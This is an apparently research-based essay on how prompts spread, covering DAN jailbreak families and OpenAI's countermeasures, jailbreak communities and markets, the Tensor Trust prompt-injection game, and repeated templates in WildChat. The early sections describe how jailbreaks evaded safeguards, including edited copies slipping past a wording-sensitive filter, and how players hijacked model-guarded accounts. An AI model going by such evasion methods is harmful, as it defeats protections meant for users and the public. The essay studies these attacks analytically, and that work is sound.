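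OpenAI's early response was fairly relaxed. Its president, Greg Brockman, reposted one of Albert's jailbreak posts and wrote that "democratized red teaming" was one reason the company released its models. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) A spokesperson told Metz that OpenAI learned from such experiments but would warn, suspend or ban people who kept sending prompts that broke its rules.

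Shen and colleagues measured OpenAI's technical response by repeating their tests on three dated versions of GPT-3.5.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Questions answered with no jailbreak prompt | With prompts from the 11 largest families | With prompts from smaller families |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

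The June version was almost as easy to jailbreak as the March one. In the November version, about 71% of the tested prompts from the large families succeeded less than a tenth of the time. The model responded to plain questions much as before, so OpenAI hadn't just made it more cautious overall. When the researchers attached the failed prompts to harmless questions, such as a simple sum, the model refused those too. They concluded that OpenAI had probably added an unannounced safeguard that reacted to the prompts themselves. For a few months, copying a famous jailbreak prompt may have made ChatGPT less likely to answer than asking the question directly. The safeguard was sensitive to wording, so an edited copy could sometimes succeed where the original failed.

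Prompts from large families had done slightly better than those from smaller ones in March and June, but in November, after the change, they did worse. Three prompts still succeeded more than 80% of the time, all from smaller families, two of them from Discord and one from FlowGPT. This pattern would be expected if OpenAI had concentrated on the best-known texts, and it suggests that the people who asked for secrecy had some reason to. Three prompts are too few to tell whether Discord's privacy protected them.

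The November change can't explain the end of the original DAN family, whose last copy in the data dates from 11 October. Shen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's earlier fixes may have ended it, but their results give this little support, because the June version still answered about two-thirds of the questions. OpenAI may have changed something between June and October, or people may have moved on to newer families.

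Even so, most of the wording seems to have changed slowly. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on jailbreak prompts from the first month of a ten-month dataset, February to December 2023, and did not retrain it. The share of jailbreak prompts it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months, so the great majority of later prompts still resembled the early ones closely enough for it to catch them. The true rate of change may have been higher. Many of the prompts came from old snapshots of Jailbreak Chat, weighted by votes, and according to Shen and colleagues that site had stopped adding prompts after May. People can keep voting for old prompts long after newer ones have appeared elsewhere.

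### What later conversations show

Shen and colleagues had only posts to work with. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) covers about 2.2 million real conversations from six collections. Nearly 2 million came from LMSYS and WildChat, two public collections of chatbot conversations. The rest came from the OASST2 dataset, two sets from public red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON, and ShareGPT, a site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations.

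The researchers wanted to know whether jailbreak attempts were becoming more sophisticated. They measured the complexity of users' messages in a dozen ways, including length, variety of vocabulary and how far a computer could compress the text. They then compared the measurements using Cliff's delta, a number between −1 and 1. If X is a value from a randomly chosen jailbreak conversation and Y is one from a randomly chosen normal conversation,

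δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y)

A delta of 0 means that neither kind tends to score higher. The largest difference was in length, where a delta of 0.20 means that the jailbreak message was longer in about 60% of pairs, ignoring ties. Nearly all the other differences were negligible, and the complexity of users' messages stayed stable over time.

The chatbot's answers, however, became less toxic. Creo and colleagues present this as evidence that safety measures were improving while attackers' methods were not, which would contradict the usual picture of an arms race. The evidence of change over time comes only from WildChat, because the other collections either had no dates or covered short periods. Toxicity dropped once, in June 2023, and then stayed at about the new level, apart from a slight rise in the last month. The researchers attribute the drop to an update of the models.

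Their definition of a jailbreak is a bigger problem for studying DAN. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if an automatic classifier found both the user's messages and the chatbot's answers toxic, whatever the user had intended. This would include an exchange of insults but miss a polite answer to a dangerous question. Shen and colleagues got hardly any toxic answers with the original DAN prompts, so this method would probably miss most successful jailbreaks by the DAN family of prompts. The definition may also explain why the June 2023 update appears to be a turning point in one study and makes almost no difference in the other.

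The same difference in definitions helps explain why their findings on length differ. Shen and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times as many as ordinary shared prompts, and that they became longer over the year. Creo and colleagues found only a small difference, but most of the conversations they classified as jailbreaks needn't have contained a template.

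Stable complexity is also a poor measure of the skill behind a copied prompt, because thousands of people can paste a text that only one of them could have written. Creo and colleagues themselves warn that ordinary users could replicate more sophisticated jailbreaks if researchers or other experts developed them.

### Where the communities gather now

By late 2025, jailbreaking the best-protected models took much more work than it had in the days of DAN. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that every leading model was still vulnerable, but that the time needed to jailbreak some of them had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. These times are for expert testers and don't measure how often a prompt copied from a forum still works.

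Reddit has become less important. In December 2025 it banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which, according to PiunikaWeb (2025), had over 229,000 users, about 17 times as many as when Shen and colleagues studied it. Reddit cited a rule that usually covers interference with normal use of the site. PiunikaWeb reported that many displaced users were joining Discord servers and some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms. X announced terms that would forbid jailbreaking from 15 January 2026.

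The ban may have had as much to do with what members made as with the prompts they shared. The *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office describes a community "dedicated to evading AI safety measures" that moderators or hosts had since removed for policy violations.

One member asked for a picture of a woman in a bikini, and another made the image and shared it. In an exchange like this, the person who wants the image doesn't need the prompt. The letter doesn't name the community, though the description would fit r/ChatGPTJailbreak.

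The remaining communities have spread across several platforms. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* summarises 2026 research by Open Measures, a company that monitors online threats. People discover jailbreaking methods on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. They also use X to advertise and to lead people to the Discord servers, although the report's author, Ryan Aliapoulios, calls this part a subjective interpretation. Of the main platforms from 2023, only Discord is still central in this account.

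The single copied prompt may matter less too. In *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, Stevens draws on material that the security company Bitsight gathered from forums, GitHub, Telegram and private messages between July 2025 and July 2026. She describes the early copied prompts as mostly unverified and often useless, and says users have since moved on to other techniques. Bitsight and Open Measures both sell information about threats, so both have a reason to stress how serious and organised the activity has become. Neither source gives a count of prompts, accounts or copies comparable to the one from 2023, and the move towards closed channels would make such a count harder to repeat.

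*Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found a subscription service called Luciferus being sold on a hacking forum as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. Its customers pay for an uncensored model, so they don't need to copy a jailbreak template.

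## Copying recorded in full in the game Tensor Trust

The online game Tensor Trust recorded who received a prompt, whether it worked and whether the recipient then used it. Nobody had recorded this for the DAN prompts, so the data on them couldn't show how much a prompt's success helped it spread. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, used the game's records to find out which texts players copied from one another.

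### How the game worked

Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) built the game Tensor Trust to collect examples of prompt injection, in which someone writes text that leads a model to set aside its developer's instructions. Each player has a virtual bank account guarded by a language model. The player writes an opening instruction, a secret access code and a closing instruction, which together should make the model reply "access granted" to the code and refuse everything else.

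Other players try to break in without seeing the instructions or the code. An attacker submits text, and the game places it between the two instructions, where the code would normally go. If the model's whole reply is "access granted", the attacker takes 10% of the account's balance, or 5% if the owner wrote no closing instruction. Otherwise, the owner earns a small reward.

Each account also had an attack history listing every attack against it. Each entry showed the result and the money transferred, and opening it revealed the full text of the attack and the model's reply. The game's front page listed only names and amounts, so the history was the only place in the game where players could read each other's attacks. Toyer and colleagues expected players to use it to repair their defences and to find attacks worth copying. Attacking with a text therefore showed it to another person, as posting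 a Facebook status did.

Players agreed to the publication of whatever they submitted, so Chen and colleagues could use the whole database from 17 June 2023 to 17 February 2024, apart from a little content that broke the game's terms. The database holds 563,349 attack records. In about 148,000 of these, players were testing a text on their own defence or in a practice area. The other 415,644 were attacks on other players, and 7.9% of them succeeded. In all, 3,244 players attacked someone else.

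### Why this is better evidence than counting reposts

Suppose one player attacks another with a certain text, and the second player uses the same text on a third the next day. The second player may have copied it from the attack history, but may also have found it on a forum. A count of reposts leaves the same uncertainty about where each person found the text. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that researchers who only observe a network generally can't separate people's influence on their friends from the similarity between friends without strong assumptions.

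In a 2010 Facebook experiment, described in *The Role of Social Networks in Information Diffusion*, Bakshy, Marlow and colleagues (2012) randomly hid some of the links that friends had shared from the feeds of 253 million users. Users shared 0.191% of the links shown in their feeds and 0.025% of the hidden ones, so about 13% of the sharing would have happened even if the links had been hidden. Those who shared a link without seeing it in their feed typically did so within 20 hours of their friend. Anyone working from the posts alone could easily have mistaken these shares for copying.

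Chen and colleagues compared each text a player received with texts the player could plausibly have received but didn't, because they were working with old records and couldn't hide attacks at random. Each time a player first received a text, the researchers drew up to five others from attacks made in the previous 24 hours on accounts that had similar balances and used the same model. The player had not used any of these texts before and did not receive them in the following two weeks. Because each comparison is between texts for one player at one moment, differences between players in skill or eagerness to attack can't explain the result.

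The analysis covers 245,829 received texts and 1.2 million matched ones. It leaves out texts under 40 characters, many of which were short guesses, and texts containing the account's own access code. Players used 1.45% of the received texts against someone else within a week, compared with 0.03% of the matched texts. If the matched texts are a fair baseline, only about 2% of this reuse would have happened without the attack.

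Players could still have learned a text outside the game. In a launch post also called *Tensor Trust*, Watkins, Wang and colleagues (2023) invited players to a Discord server for tips and mentioned variants of DAN among the attacks from the first few weeks. Chen and colleagues reasoned that players in touch with their attackers would also pick up the attackers' other texts, but players used those no more often than the matched texts. General contact between players is therefore an unlikely explanation, though an attacker could have passed on just the one text.

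### Players copied what had worked

How often players reused a text depended heavily on what it had done to their own account.

| Result for the player who received the text | Texts received | Reused within a week | Approximate number of reuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack succeeded | 13,839 | 10.0% | 1,380 |
| It failed, but the model revealed the access code | 7,164 | 7.4% | 530 |
| Near-miss | 9,621 | 1.0% | 100 |
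| It failed | 215,205 | 0.72% | 1,550 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Players rarely reused attacks that had failed against them and were far more likely to reuse successful ones. But they received so many failed attacks that these accounted for slightly more of the reuse than successful ones did. Some players may have expected a failed attack to work on a weaker defence.

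A text that breaks one defence is probably better than average, so players might have reused it because they recognised a good text, regardless of whether it had worked against them. To check this, Chen and colleagues compared players who had received the same text with different results. Players were still 9.8 percentage points more likely to reuse the text if it had broken their defence than if it had failed. The difference was 7.3 points after further adjustments, including for the defence and the attacker.

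Near-misses, in which the model's reply began with "access granted" but went on with other words, help show what players were responding to. The game counted these as failures. A research assistant who didn't know the study's purpose read 104 such replies and judged that 69% granted access and another 29% partly did. Yet players reused near-misses about as rarely as ordinary failures, with no statistically significant difference after adjustment. In 58% of near-misses, the same attacker broke in within the hour, almost always with a different text. Players then reused the successful text in 18% of cases and the near-miss in 1.4%.

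Players seem to have chosen which texts to reuse based on the score shown next to each one in the attack history. The data on leaked access codes fit this explanation. The game counted a leak as a failed attack, but the attacker could then enter the code and take the money. Among texts that leaked a code, players reused 9.5% of those that led to a theft within an hour and 3.0% of the rest.

Players also learned from attacks without copying them exactly. Toyer and colleagues describe players taking apart the attacks that had beaten them and working the useful pieces into their own. To measure some of this borrowing, Chen and colleagues sorted the texts into families, much as other researchers did with Facebook statuses and jailbreak prompts. A text joined a family if, of all the five-character sequences found in it or in the family's first member, at least about 60% appeared in both. By this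 measure, near-misses led players to try a related text about as often as successes did. Players apparently found ideas worth developing in near-misses, even though they didn't want the exact words.

### Who copied, and how far the texts travelled

Most of the copying came from players who were already attacking often. Players who had attacked nobody in the previous week were only 0.4 percentage points more likely to reuse a successful attack than a failed one. For those who had made 50 or more attacks that week, the difference was 17.4 points. Being broken into affected which text players chose, but had no detectable effect on whether they attacked anyone in the following week.

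Chen and colleagues conclude that receiving an attack rarely turned newcomers into attackers, but there was little chance for this to happen in the game because only 77 of the 3,244 attackers had received an attack before making their first. Six of those 77 began with a text they had received.

Chen and colleagues traced 18,817 successful hijacks, meaning attacks that made the model grant access directly instead of revealing the code. In 23.2% of them, the attacker had received the same text before first using it. Such texts made up only 8.9% of the attempts, but they worked 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for original texts, which the attacker was the first to use. Original texts still accounted for 48.1% of the successful hijacks because players tried so many of them. The 23.2% is based on the order of events, so it could include some texts that a player received in the game but took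 from somewhere else.

These figures also suggest why few texts travelled far from player to player. If a tenth of the players whose defence a text breaks later use it, each user has to break about ten accounts for the reproduction number (R) to reach 1, or somewhat fewer counting reuse after failed attacks. In 82% of the cases where a player received a text and later used it, the sender had not received it from anyone in the game. The longest chain passed through seven players. Only a third of reuse included an attack on the person who had sent the text, so revenge can't have been the main motive.

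### What players did to their defences

The attack history was meant to help players defend themselves, and many did change their defences after a break-in. Chen and colleagues followed 12,531 breaches, counting a breach as the first time a family of texts hijacked a given account. The owner came back within a week after 27% of breaches, and 78% of those owners changed their defence in that time. Overall, owners changed their defence within a week after 21% of breaches.

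Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because active players often adjusted their defences. A breach raised the chance of a change within a day by only 3.3 percentage points compared with a failed attack on the same player. The true effect may be larger, since some failed attacks came just before a successful one and so were also followed by changes.

The changes do seem to have worked. The simplest evidence comes from 218 breaches in which the same family of texts attacked the account again both before and after the change. Its success rate against that account fell from 54% to 24%. Over the same periods its success rate against other players went from 30% to 28%, so the attacks themselves had become only slightly less effective. The extra improvement for the player who had changed defence is

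(24 − 54) − (28 − 30) = −28 percentage points

For their main estimate, Chen and colleagues used 203 breaches with enough attacks on both the player and others, giving more weight to those they could measure more precisely. They estimated a fall of 24.5 points relative to other defenders, with a 95% interval from about 13 to 36. Five families of texts accounted for 45% of the weight, but leaving out any one of them barely changed the estimate. Where players made no change, later attacks from the same family still succeeded 55% of the time.

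Players apparently learned to stop the attack they had seen more than the general method behind it. The relative fall was 47.4 points when Chen and colleagues counted only the exact text that had caused the breach, and 16.5 points when they defined a family more loosely.

Among owners who returned within a week, 45% attacked someone else with the same family of texts that had beaten them, and many of these also changed their own defence. But every player could see the full text in an attack history, so nobody knows how much either behaviour depended on it. A player who had only noticed missing money might also have rewritten the defence. Chen and colleagues propose experiments in which some players would see only a description of the technique, or would get the text only after making a repair. The results would also help decide how much of a harmful prompt to reproduce in a public warning.

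### How far the result applies outside the game

Tensor Trust rewarded players for attacking, and copying a successful attack was an easy way to earn more. Toyer and colleagues soon noticed that leading players were reusing attacks against weaker accounts, so they restricted the wording that high-ranked players could use against lower-ranked ones. Without this rule, players might have copied even more. Outside the game, most people who come across a harmful prompt have much less to gain from using it.

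The players were also few and unusually keen. The reuse rates are averages over received texts rather than people, and 46% of those texts went to players who had made at least 50 attacks in the previous week. A typical person who sees a prompt on Reddit would probably behave more like the occasional players, who copied little.

The models were weak by current standards. In the game, 78% of the attacks targeted accounts guarded by GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model withstood only 18% of the hijacks in a test that Toyer and colleagues built from the game, though they chose attacks that fooled models of its generation. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, report that OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini withstood 86% of the attacks in a different test based on Tensor Trust, and 94% after extra training. If such models guarded the accounts, players would receive fewer successful texts and have less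 worth copying.

The clear score may be the hardest feature to find elsewhere. In Tensor Trust, each text got its own result immediately. Chess also has a clear result, but it comes about 40 moves after the opening and depends on all the moves in between. Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman (2023), in *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess*, studied 3.45 million games and found a more mixed pattern. The popularity of some moves was consistent with players copying winners or famous grandmasters, while for others, players seemed to favour rare moves.

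Chatbot users get an answer quickly but have to judge for themselves whether a prompt improved it. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?*, tested the popular advice to offer a chatbot a tip or threaten it. They asked five models difficult multiple-choice questions, repeating each question 25 times with each version of the prompt. The tips and threats made no meaningful difference overall, but on single questions they could raise the success rate by as much as 36 percentage points or lower it by as much as 35. A person who tried such a phrase once could easily get a better answer and recommend the phrase to others, even though it didn't help in general.

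## Repeated templates in a public archive of chatbot conversations

Providers keep most records of ordinary chatbot use private. WildChat, one of the collections that Creo and colleagues searched for jailbreaks, is among the largest public exceptions. It holds millions of real conversations, and a large share of them begin with the same few hundred texts. The archive rarely shows whether a person pasted the text or a program sent it.

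### Who used WildChat

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered two free chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a website where programmers share AI models. Before typing anything, visitors had to agree, on two successive screens, to let the researchers collect and publish their conversations. Visitors didn't need an account, so the main way to tell them apart is by IP address (the number of an internet connection), which the researchers scrambled before publication. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers gathered about 1.04 million conversations from 204,736 addresses. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, extends to July 2025. Its public version has 3.2 million conversations and leaves out another 1.54 million that were toxic.

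People who look for a chatbot on Hugging Face are likely to work with computers. Zhao and colleagues add that links to the service on several Reddit forums may have brought in a disproportionate number of users from those forums. They say anonymity may also have attracted people who wanted conversations they would avoid on a site that required registration.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared these users with about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among people who used each service on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5% of conversations in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot. Creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%, while travel was less common in WildChat, at 0.6% against 3.2%. Overall, WildChat users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Any count of templates in WildChat therefore describes an unusual group of people, even before accounting for automated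 use.

### 774 openings

Hicke and Tomlinson called a conversation "templated" if its exact first 500 characters opened at least 100 conversations. They found 774 such openings in WildChat-4.8M, which accounted for about 1.25 million conversations, or 39% of the dataset. The ten most common made up over 15% of the dataset.

The most common template, which tells the model to play a chatbot in a group chat for players of the online game Blockman Go, occurred 200,698 times (6.27%). The second, which asks for prompts for the image generator Midjourney, occurred 145,547 times (4.55%). The counts then drop quickly, to 44,020 for a template that generates synthetic data, 33,691 for one about writing on films in Russian, and 24,949 for one that asks whether a text is a job advertisement.

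The 39% figure excludes many templates like those shared on Reddit. "/human" is too short to count. The 64-word pencil prompt is also too short, because the user's own paragraph would begin before the 500th character. Most successful jailbreak prompts are probably missing too, since their conversations were more likely to be toxic.

Some of the repetition may come from duplicate records. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) removed conversations whose identifying code matched another's, which reduced the total from 3.2 million to 2.87 million. Hicke and Tomlinson seem to have counted the duplicates, since their percentages match the larger total. It is unclear how many of the duplicates were templated.

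### Signs of automated use

Nine of the ten most frequent templates occur in intense spikes after September 2024. These spikes probably come from automated programs rather than from people copying a viral prompt. The tasks include labelling names in financial texts, putting recipe ingredients into a standard format and summarising job advertisements. Few people would do any of these by hand thousands of times, but a company or hobbyist with a database might want a program to do it.

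Several of the templates begin with labels such as "System:", which programmers use to separate instructions from a user's message. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes many WildChat users who tried to get around the service's restrictions by putting instructions and earlier exchanges into the first message. The service was free and required no account, so a programmer could have used it to avoid paying OpenAI for the same model.

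During the spikes, the number of addresses rose along with the number of conversations, and a smaller share of conversations came from addresses that had appeared before. The original release had about five conversations per address. WildChat-4.8M has fewer than two, although the missing toxic conversations account for some of the difference. A program that sends its requests through many addresses would produce this pattern, so a large number of addresses isn't good evidence of a large number of people.

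Hicke and Tomlinson therefore left everything after August 2024 out of their main analysis. Removing only the templated conversations would have reduced the spikes by more than half but left an abnormal number of conversations and addresses. They think their strict definition probably missed other automated use.

A program presumably attached the Blockman Go template to each message, but the messages themselves may well have come from players in the group chat. If so, one author's text shaped the answers that many strangers received, without their having to copy it or even see it. The packaged jailbreak services of 2023 worked similarly.

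### The Midjourney template

The Midjourney template is the only one of the top ten that doesn't fit the pattern of late spikes. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *WildVis*, mapped conversations by the similarity of their first messages, and requests for Midjourney prompts already formed a separate cluster. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, found one template, which they didn't name, in 81,196 WildChat conversations. This was very probably the Midjourney template, because only two templates in the larger release have that many copies and the other spiked after September 2024. If so, more than half of the Midjourney template's recorded uses came before May 2024.

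People could find the template on public websites. Prompts4All's *Act as a midjourney prompt generator (2)* and a page on the prompt site Fewlogs both print it, with a blank for the subject of the picture. The model is supposed to reply with four detailed descriptions that the user can paste into Midjourney. Coach Growth Kit's *Midjourney Generating AI Images* has a longer variant with a different first sentence. It specifies version 4 of Midjourney, while the other two specify version 5, so it may preserve an older wording. All three copies are unsigned and undated, and the template's author and first appearance are still unknown.

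In the Prompts4All copy, the gap comes about 480 characters in, within the first 500 characters that Hicke and Tomlinson compared. Users in the 145,547 matching conversations must therefore have left the gap alone, filled it with the same words, or used a version with the gap somewhere else. If many other users filled it with different words, the template family is larger than the count suggests.

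Researchers disagree about who sent these prompts. Deng and colleagues describe users asking the chatbot for help with Midjourney. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) attributes WildChat's large template families to bots and gives image generation as an example. Steady use over many months could come from people who kept finding the template on websites or from a program that ran every day. The 81,196 copies average roughly 210 a day and equal about 8% of the conversations in the original release. That is a lot for one prompt on a little-known service, so a program or a few very heavy users probably sent a large share of them.

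Zhao and colleagues report that many of the jailbreak prompts in WildChat were exact copies of texts circulating online, which is the archive's best evidence that people copied prompts from public sites into a chatbot. They also count the distinct addresses that used each of the seven most prominent jailbreak prompts in the original release, which Hicke and Tomlinson don't do for any template. The most frequent of the seven, a prompt for sexual stories, occurred 3,903 times but came from only 211 addresses, about 18 uses each. DAN occurred less often, 2,337 times, but came from more than twice as many addresses (531), about four uses each.

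Zhao and colleagues also found that DAN had the lowest success rate of the seven, at 16%, while the others ranged from 38% to 71%. But they counted only toxic replies as successes, which probably leaves out most of DAN's successes, as with Creo and colleagues' definition. The low rate therefore may not contradict the finding from Tensor Trust that players copied what worked.

The seven prompts occurred 9,845 times in total, which is just under 1% of the number of conversations. The best-known jailbreak prompts were a small part of the traffic, even though the archive attracted people interested in jailbreaking.

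### When are two prompts the same template?

All these figures depend on a rule for deciding which prompts belong together. The rule that needs the least computation is to compare the opening characters. A computer can convert each opening into a short code and count how often each code occurs, reading every conversation only once. But one early edit puts a copy in a different group. The Coach Growth Kit variant begins "You will now act as a prompt generator" and the Prompts4All copy begins "As a prompt generator", so this rule would separate them no matter how much of the remaining text they share.

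Edit distance allows for small changes. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer text gives a similarity score:

similarity = 1 − (edits needed / characters in the longer text)

An exact-match rule treats the prompts "roast me based on our past chats" and "roast me based on all our past chats" as unrelated. The second has 36 characters and differs from the first by four, the three letters of "all" and a space, so their similarity is 1 − 4/36 ≈ 0.89.

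Another method is to break each text into overlapping sequences of words or characters and count how many the texts share. The studies of Facebook statuses and Tensor Trust both used a version of this. The shorter prompt has five three-word sequences and the longer one has six. They share three: "roast me based", "me based on" and "our past chats". There are eight different sequences in all, so the similarity is 3/8 = 0.375.

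The two methods give very different scores to the same edit because one added word breaks every sequence that spanned that point. The effect is much smaller in a long text. Adding a word to the middle of a 200-word prompt would normally leave a similarity of about 0.98, so a threshold that works well for long templates can put copies of a short one in separate groups.

Neither method accounts for the meaning of the words. Changing one letter of the original prompt turns a request for mockery into a request for praise, and both methods score that as the smaller change.

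| Compared with "roast me based on our past chats" | Identical? | Edit-distance similarity | Three-word sequences shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| "roast me based on all our past chats" | No | 0.89 | 3 of 8 (0.375) |
| "toast me based on our past chats" | No | 0.97 | 4 of 6 (0.67) |

Comparing every pair of texts also takes too long for a large archive, since 3.2 million conversations make about five trillion pairs. A method called MinHash reduces the work of measuring how many sequences texts share. It uses a hash function, which turns each sequence into a random-looking number, and keeps only the smallest number for each text. The chance that two texts have the same smallest number equals the share of sequences they have in common, which is 0.375 for the two roast prompts. Repeating this with 100 hash functions gives each text a list of 100 numbers, and the proportion that match between two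 texts estimates their similarity. For the roast prompts, the estimate would usually be within about 0.05 of the true value.

To avoid comparing all the lists, the computer can divide each one into 20 blocks of five numbers and compare only texts that match on an entire block. If J is the similarity, the chance that a pair matches on at least one block is

1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰

This probability is over 99.9% when J is 0.8, but only about 14% when J is 0.375. The method would find nearly all close copies of a long template but would probably miss the two roast prompts, unless the researcher chose smaller blocks.

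Grouping prompts by meaning uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that researchers also use to measure how similar chatbot answers are. Deng and colleagues made their map this way, from the first message of each conversation. A good embedding model should put the two roast prompts close together, along with "make fun of me using what you remember", which shares no three-word sequence with either. But similar meaning is weaker evidence of copying than similar wording, because two people can independently ask for the same thing. Translated copies are also a problem, because some clusters in Deng and colleagues' first maps were based on language instead of subject.

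The choice of method matters more in WildChat than it did for the 2023 jailbreak prompts, where it made little difference to the number of groups. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* applied a rule based on repeated seven-word sequences to about a million English conversations and removed 76% of them. Hicke and Tomlinson's 39% came from a different selection of conversations, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. Still, seven shared words are much weaker evidence of copying or automation than 500 identical characters.

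### Studies of what people use chatbots for

When a study samples conversations at random, a template's weight depends on how often people or programs sent it. Suppose homework makes up 18% of the conversations that people start in their own words. If templates for other tasks make up 39% of the archive, homework's share of the whole archive is only about 11%, even though the number of homework conversations hasn't fallen.

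Jeremy Merrill and Rachel Lerman reduced this problem in a 2024 analysis for The Washington Post. According to an extract in beSpacific's *What do people really ask chatbots?*, they began with nearly 200,000 English conversations and focused on the first prompt each user submitted each day, which left nearly 40,000. Someone who pasted the Midjourney template 50 times in a day would have counted once. Willison's *What do people really ask chatbots?* gives their results for a random sample of 458 queries, of which 21% were creative writing and role-play, 18% homework help and 7% coding.

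Zhao and colleagues had classified 1,000 conversations without any such limit and put 61.9% of them under "assisting or creative writing". That category is broader than the Post's, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from repetition. The Post also wrote that researchers considered the conversations "largely representative" of how people use chatbots. Hicke and Tomlinson's comparison with Copilot contradicts that view.

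*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) randomly sampled 100,000 conversations from the English part of the original release, after excluding immediate refusals and anything tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. None of these exclusions targets harmless templates. The template that Naous and colleagues found in 81,196 conversations would make up about 17% of that English part, so the sample could contain about 17,000 copies. Because this template asks the chatbot to write Midjourney prompts, an overall failure rate would then depend heavily on how well it does that task.

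Hicke and Tomlinson repeated their analysis without the templated conversations, and the trends they had found in WildChat hardly changed. Templates are a bigger problem for estimates of how common each use of the chatbot is.

### Training data and filters

A model trained on an archive is trained on every copy of a repeated text. This particularly concerned Naous and colleagues, who trained a model to imitate chatbot users so that developers could test chatbots with it. Without a filter, their model would have learned to open conversations very often with a long block of instructions about Midjourney. They removed near-duplicates, which reduced the number of English conversations from 478,498 to 384,336.

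Repeats can also make a model look better than it is. Naous and colleagues kept each user's conversations together, so nobody appeared in both the training and test data. But if two users had pasted the same template, copies could still have ended up in both sets, and the model could have scored well just by memorizing the template. Removing near-duplicates makes this much less likely.

The harm to an ordinary chatbot may be smaller. Zhao and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 on unfiltered WildChat conversations, and it slightly outscored two other open models of the same size on a standard test. But their data came from before mid-July 2023, long before the large spikes.

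Researchers now commonly filter WildChat before using it, and their rules vary with their purpose. Karvonen and colleagues wanted a wide range of prompts that might produce surprising behaviour, so they kept at most five with the same opening. *MemBubble* (2026), which tests how a chatbot's memory affects the variety of its answers, kept only one.

| Study | Conversations grouped together | Kept from each group |
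|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | Same first 100 characters, ignoring spacing | Up to five |
| *MemBubble* | Same first 200 characters, if the opening has at least 60 | The one with the most messages |
| *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* | Same first seven words in at least 50 conversations and same first twelve in at least 15, or the same first message in at least 50 | None |
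| Hicke and Tomlinson, in a separate check | Same first 500 characters in at least 100 conversations | None |

Keeping no copies is reasonable for a model that should sound like a person typing, but it also removes messages from people who pasted a popular prompt. Keeping one or five copies preserves some trace of the template but loses the number of copies, which a study of how prompts spread would need. All four rules depend on the prompt's opening, so the two versions of the Midjourney template would count as separate groups, and Karvonen and colleagues' rule could keep five copies of each.

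A single person can also repeat a theme in many different words, which none of these rules would catch. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* dealt with one very prolific user by deleting every conversation that mentioned any of four characters from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club*. This would also have deleted other users' conversations that mentioned them.

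## TikTok prompts that ask ChatGPT about its user

ChatGPT can refer to a user's past conversations, and since October 2024 people on X, TikTok and Instagram have shared short prompts that use this ability to have it describe, tease, draw or say goodbye to the user. Two people who paste the same prompt get different answers, and many users post theirs. The chatbots behind WildChat had no memory of their visitors, so asking one "What do you know about me?" would have revealed very little.

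### Five trends in two years

In October 2024, the X user @tomowenmorgan suggested asking ChatGPT for "one thing you can tell me about myself that I may not know". According to the Daily Dot's *ChatGPT users ‘gobsmacked’ over ‘God prompt’*, viral posts like this one increased interest in AI as a tool for self-discovery. The article is mainly about the "God prompt", a longer text that the TikTok creator @robonuggets found in a Reddit thread. It tells the model to act as an AI with 76.6 times the ability of GPT-4 and analyse the user's hidden fears. The number can't make the model more capable, though it may make the user expect more from the answer. The TikTok video got over 1.1 million views. The apparent original author deleted the Reddit post after a reader said the prompt had made them cry, but the Daily Dot linked to a full copy.

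In December 2025, TikTok users filmed themselves asking ChatGPT to name "the most ridiculous thing" they had asked it that year. The Daily Dot's *Women are asking ChatGPT to reveal their most unhinged question of 2025* reports that the videos spread quickly on TikTok and Reddit, but gives no overall figure for their spread.

The caricature prompt followed in early February 2026. It asks for a caricature of "me and my job based on everything you know about me", and users attach a selfie. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Caricature Trend Guide* reported that thousands of people had posted their caricatures within a week.

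In the "fake goodbye" trend, which appeared in the autumn, a user tells ChatGPT that they are about to delete the app, then posts a screenshot of the reply. The influencer Alexandra Cross popularized the joke, and by 2 October a single repost on X had passed 14 million views, according to The News International's *ChatGPT's 'fake goodbye' trend goes viral* (2026).

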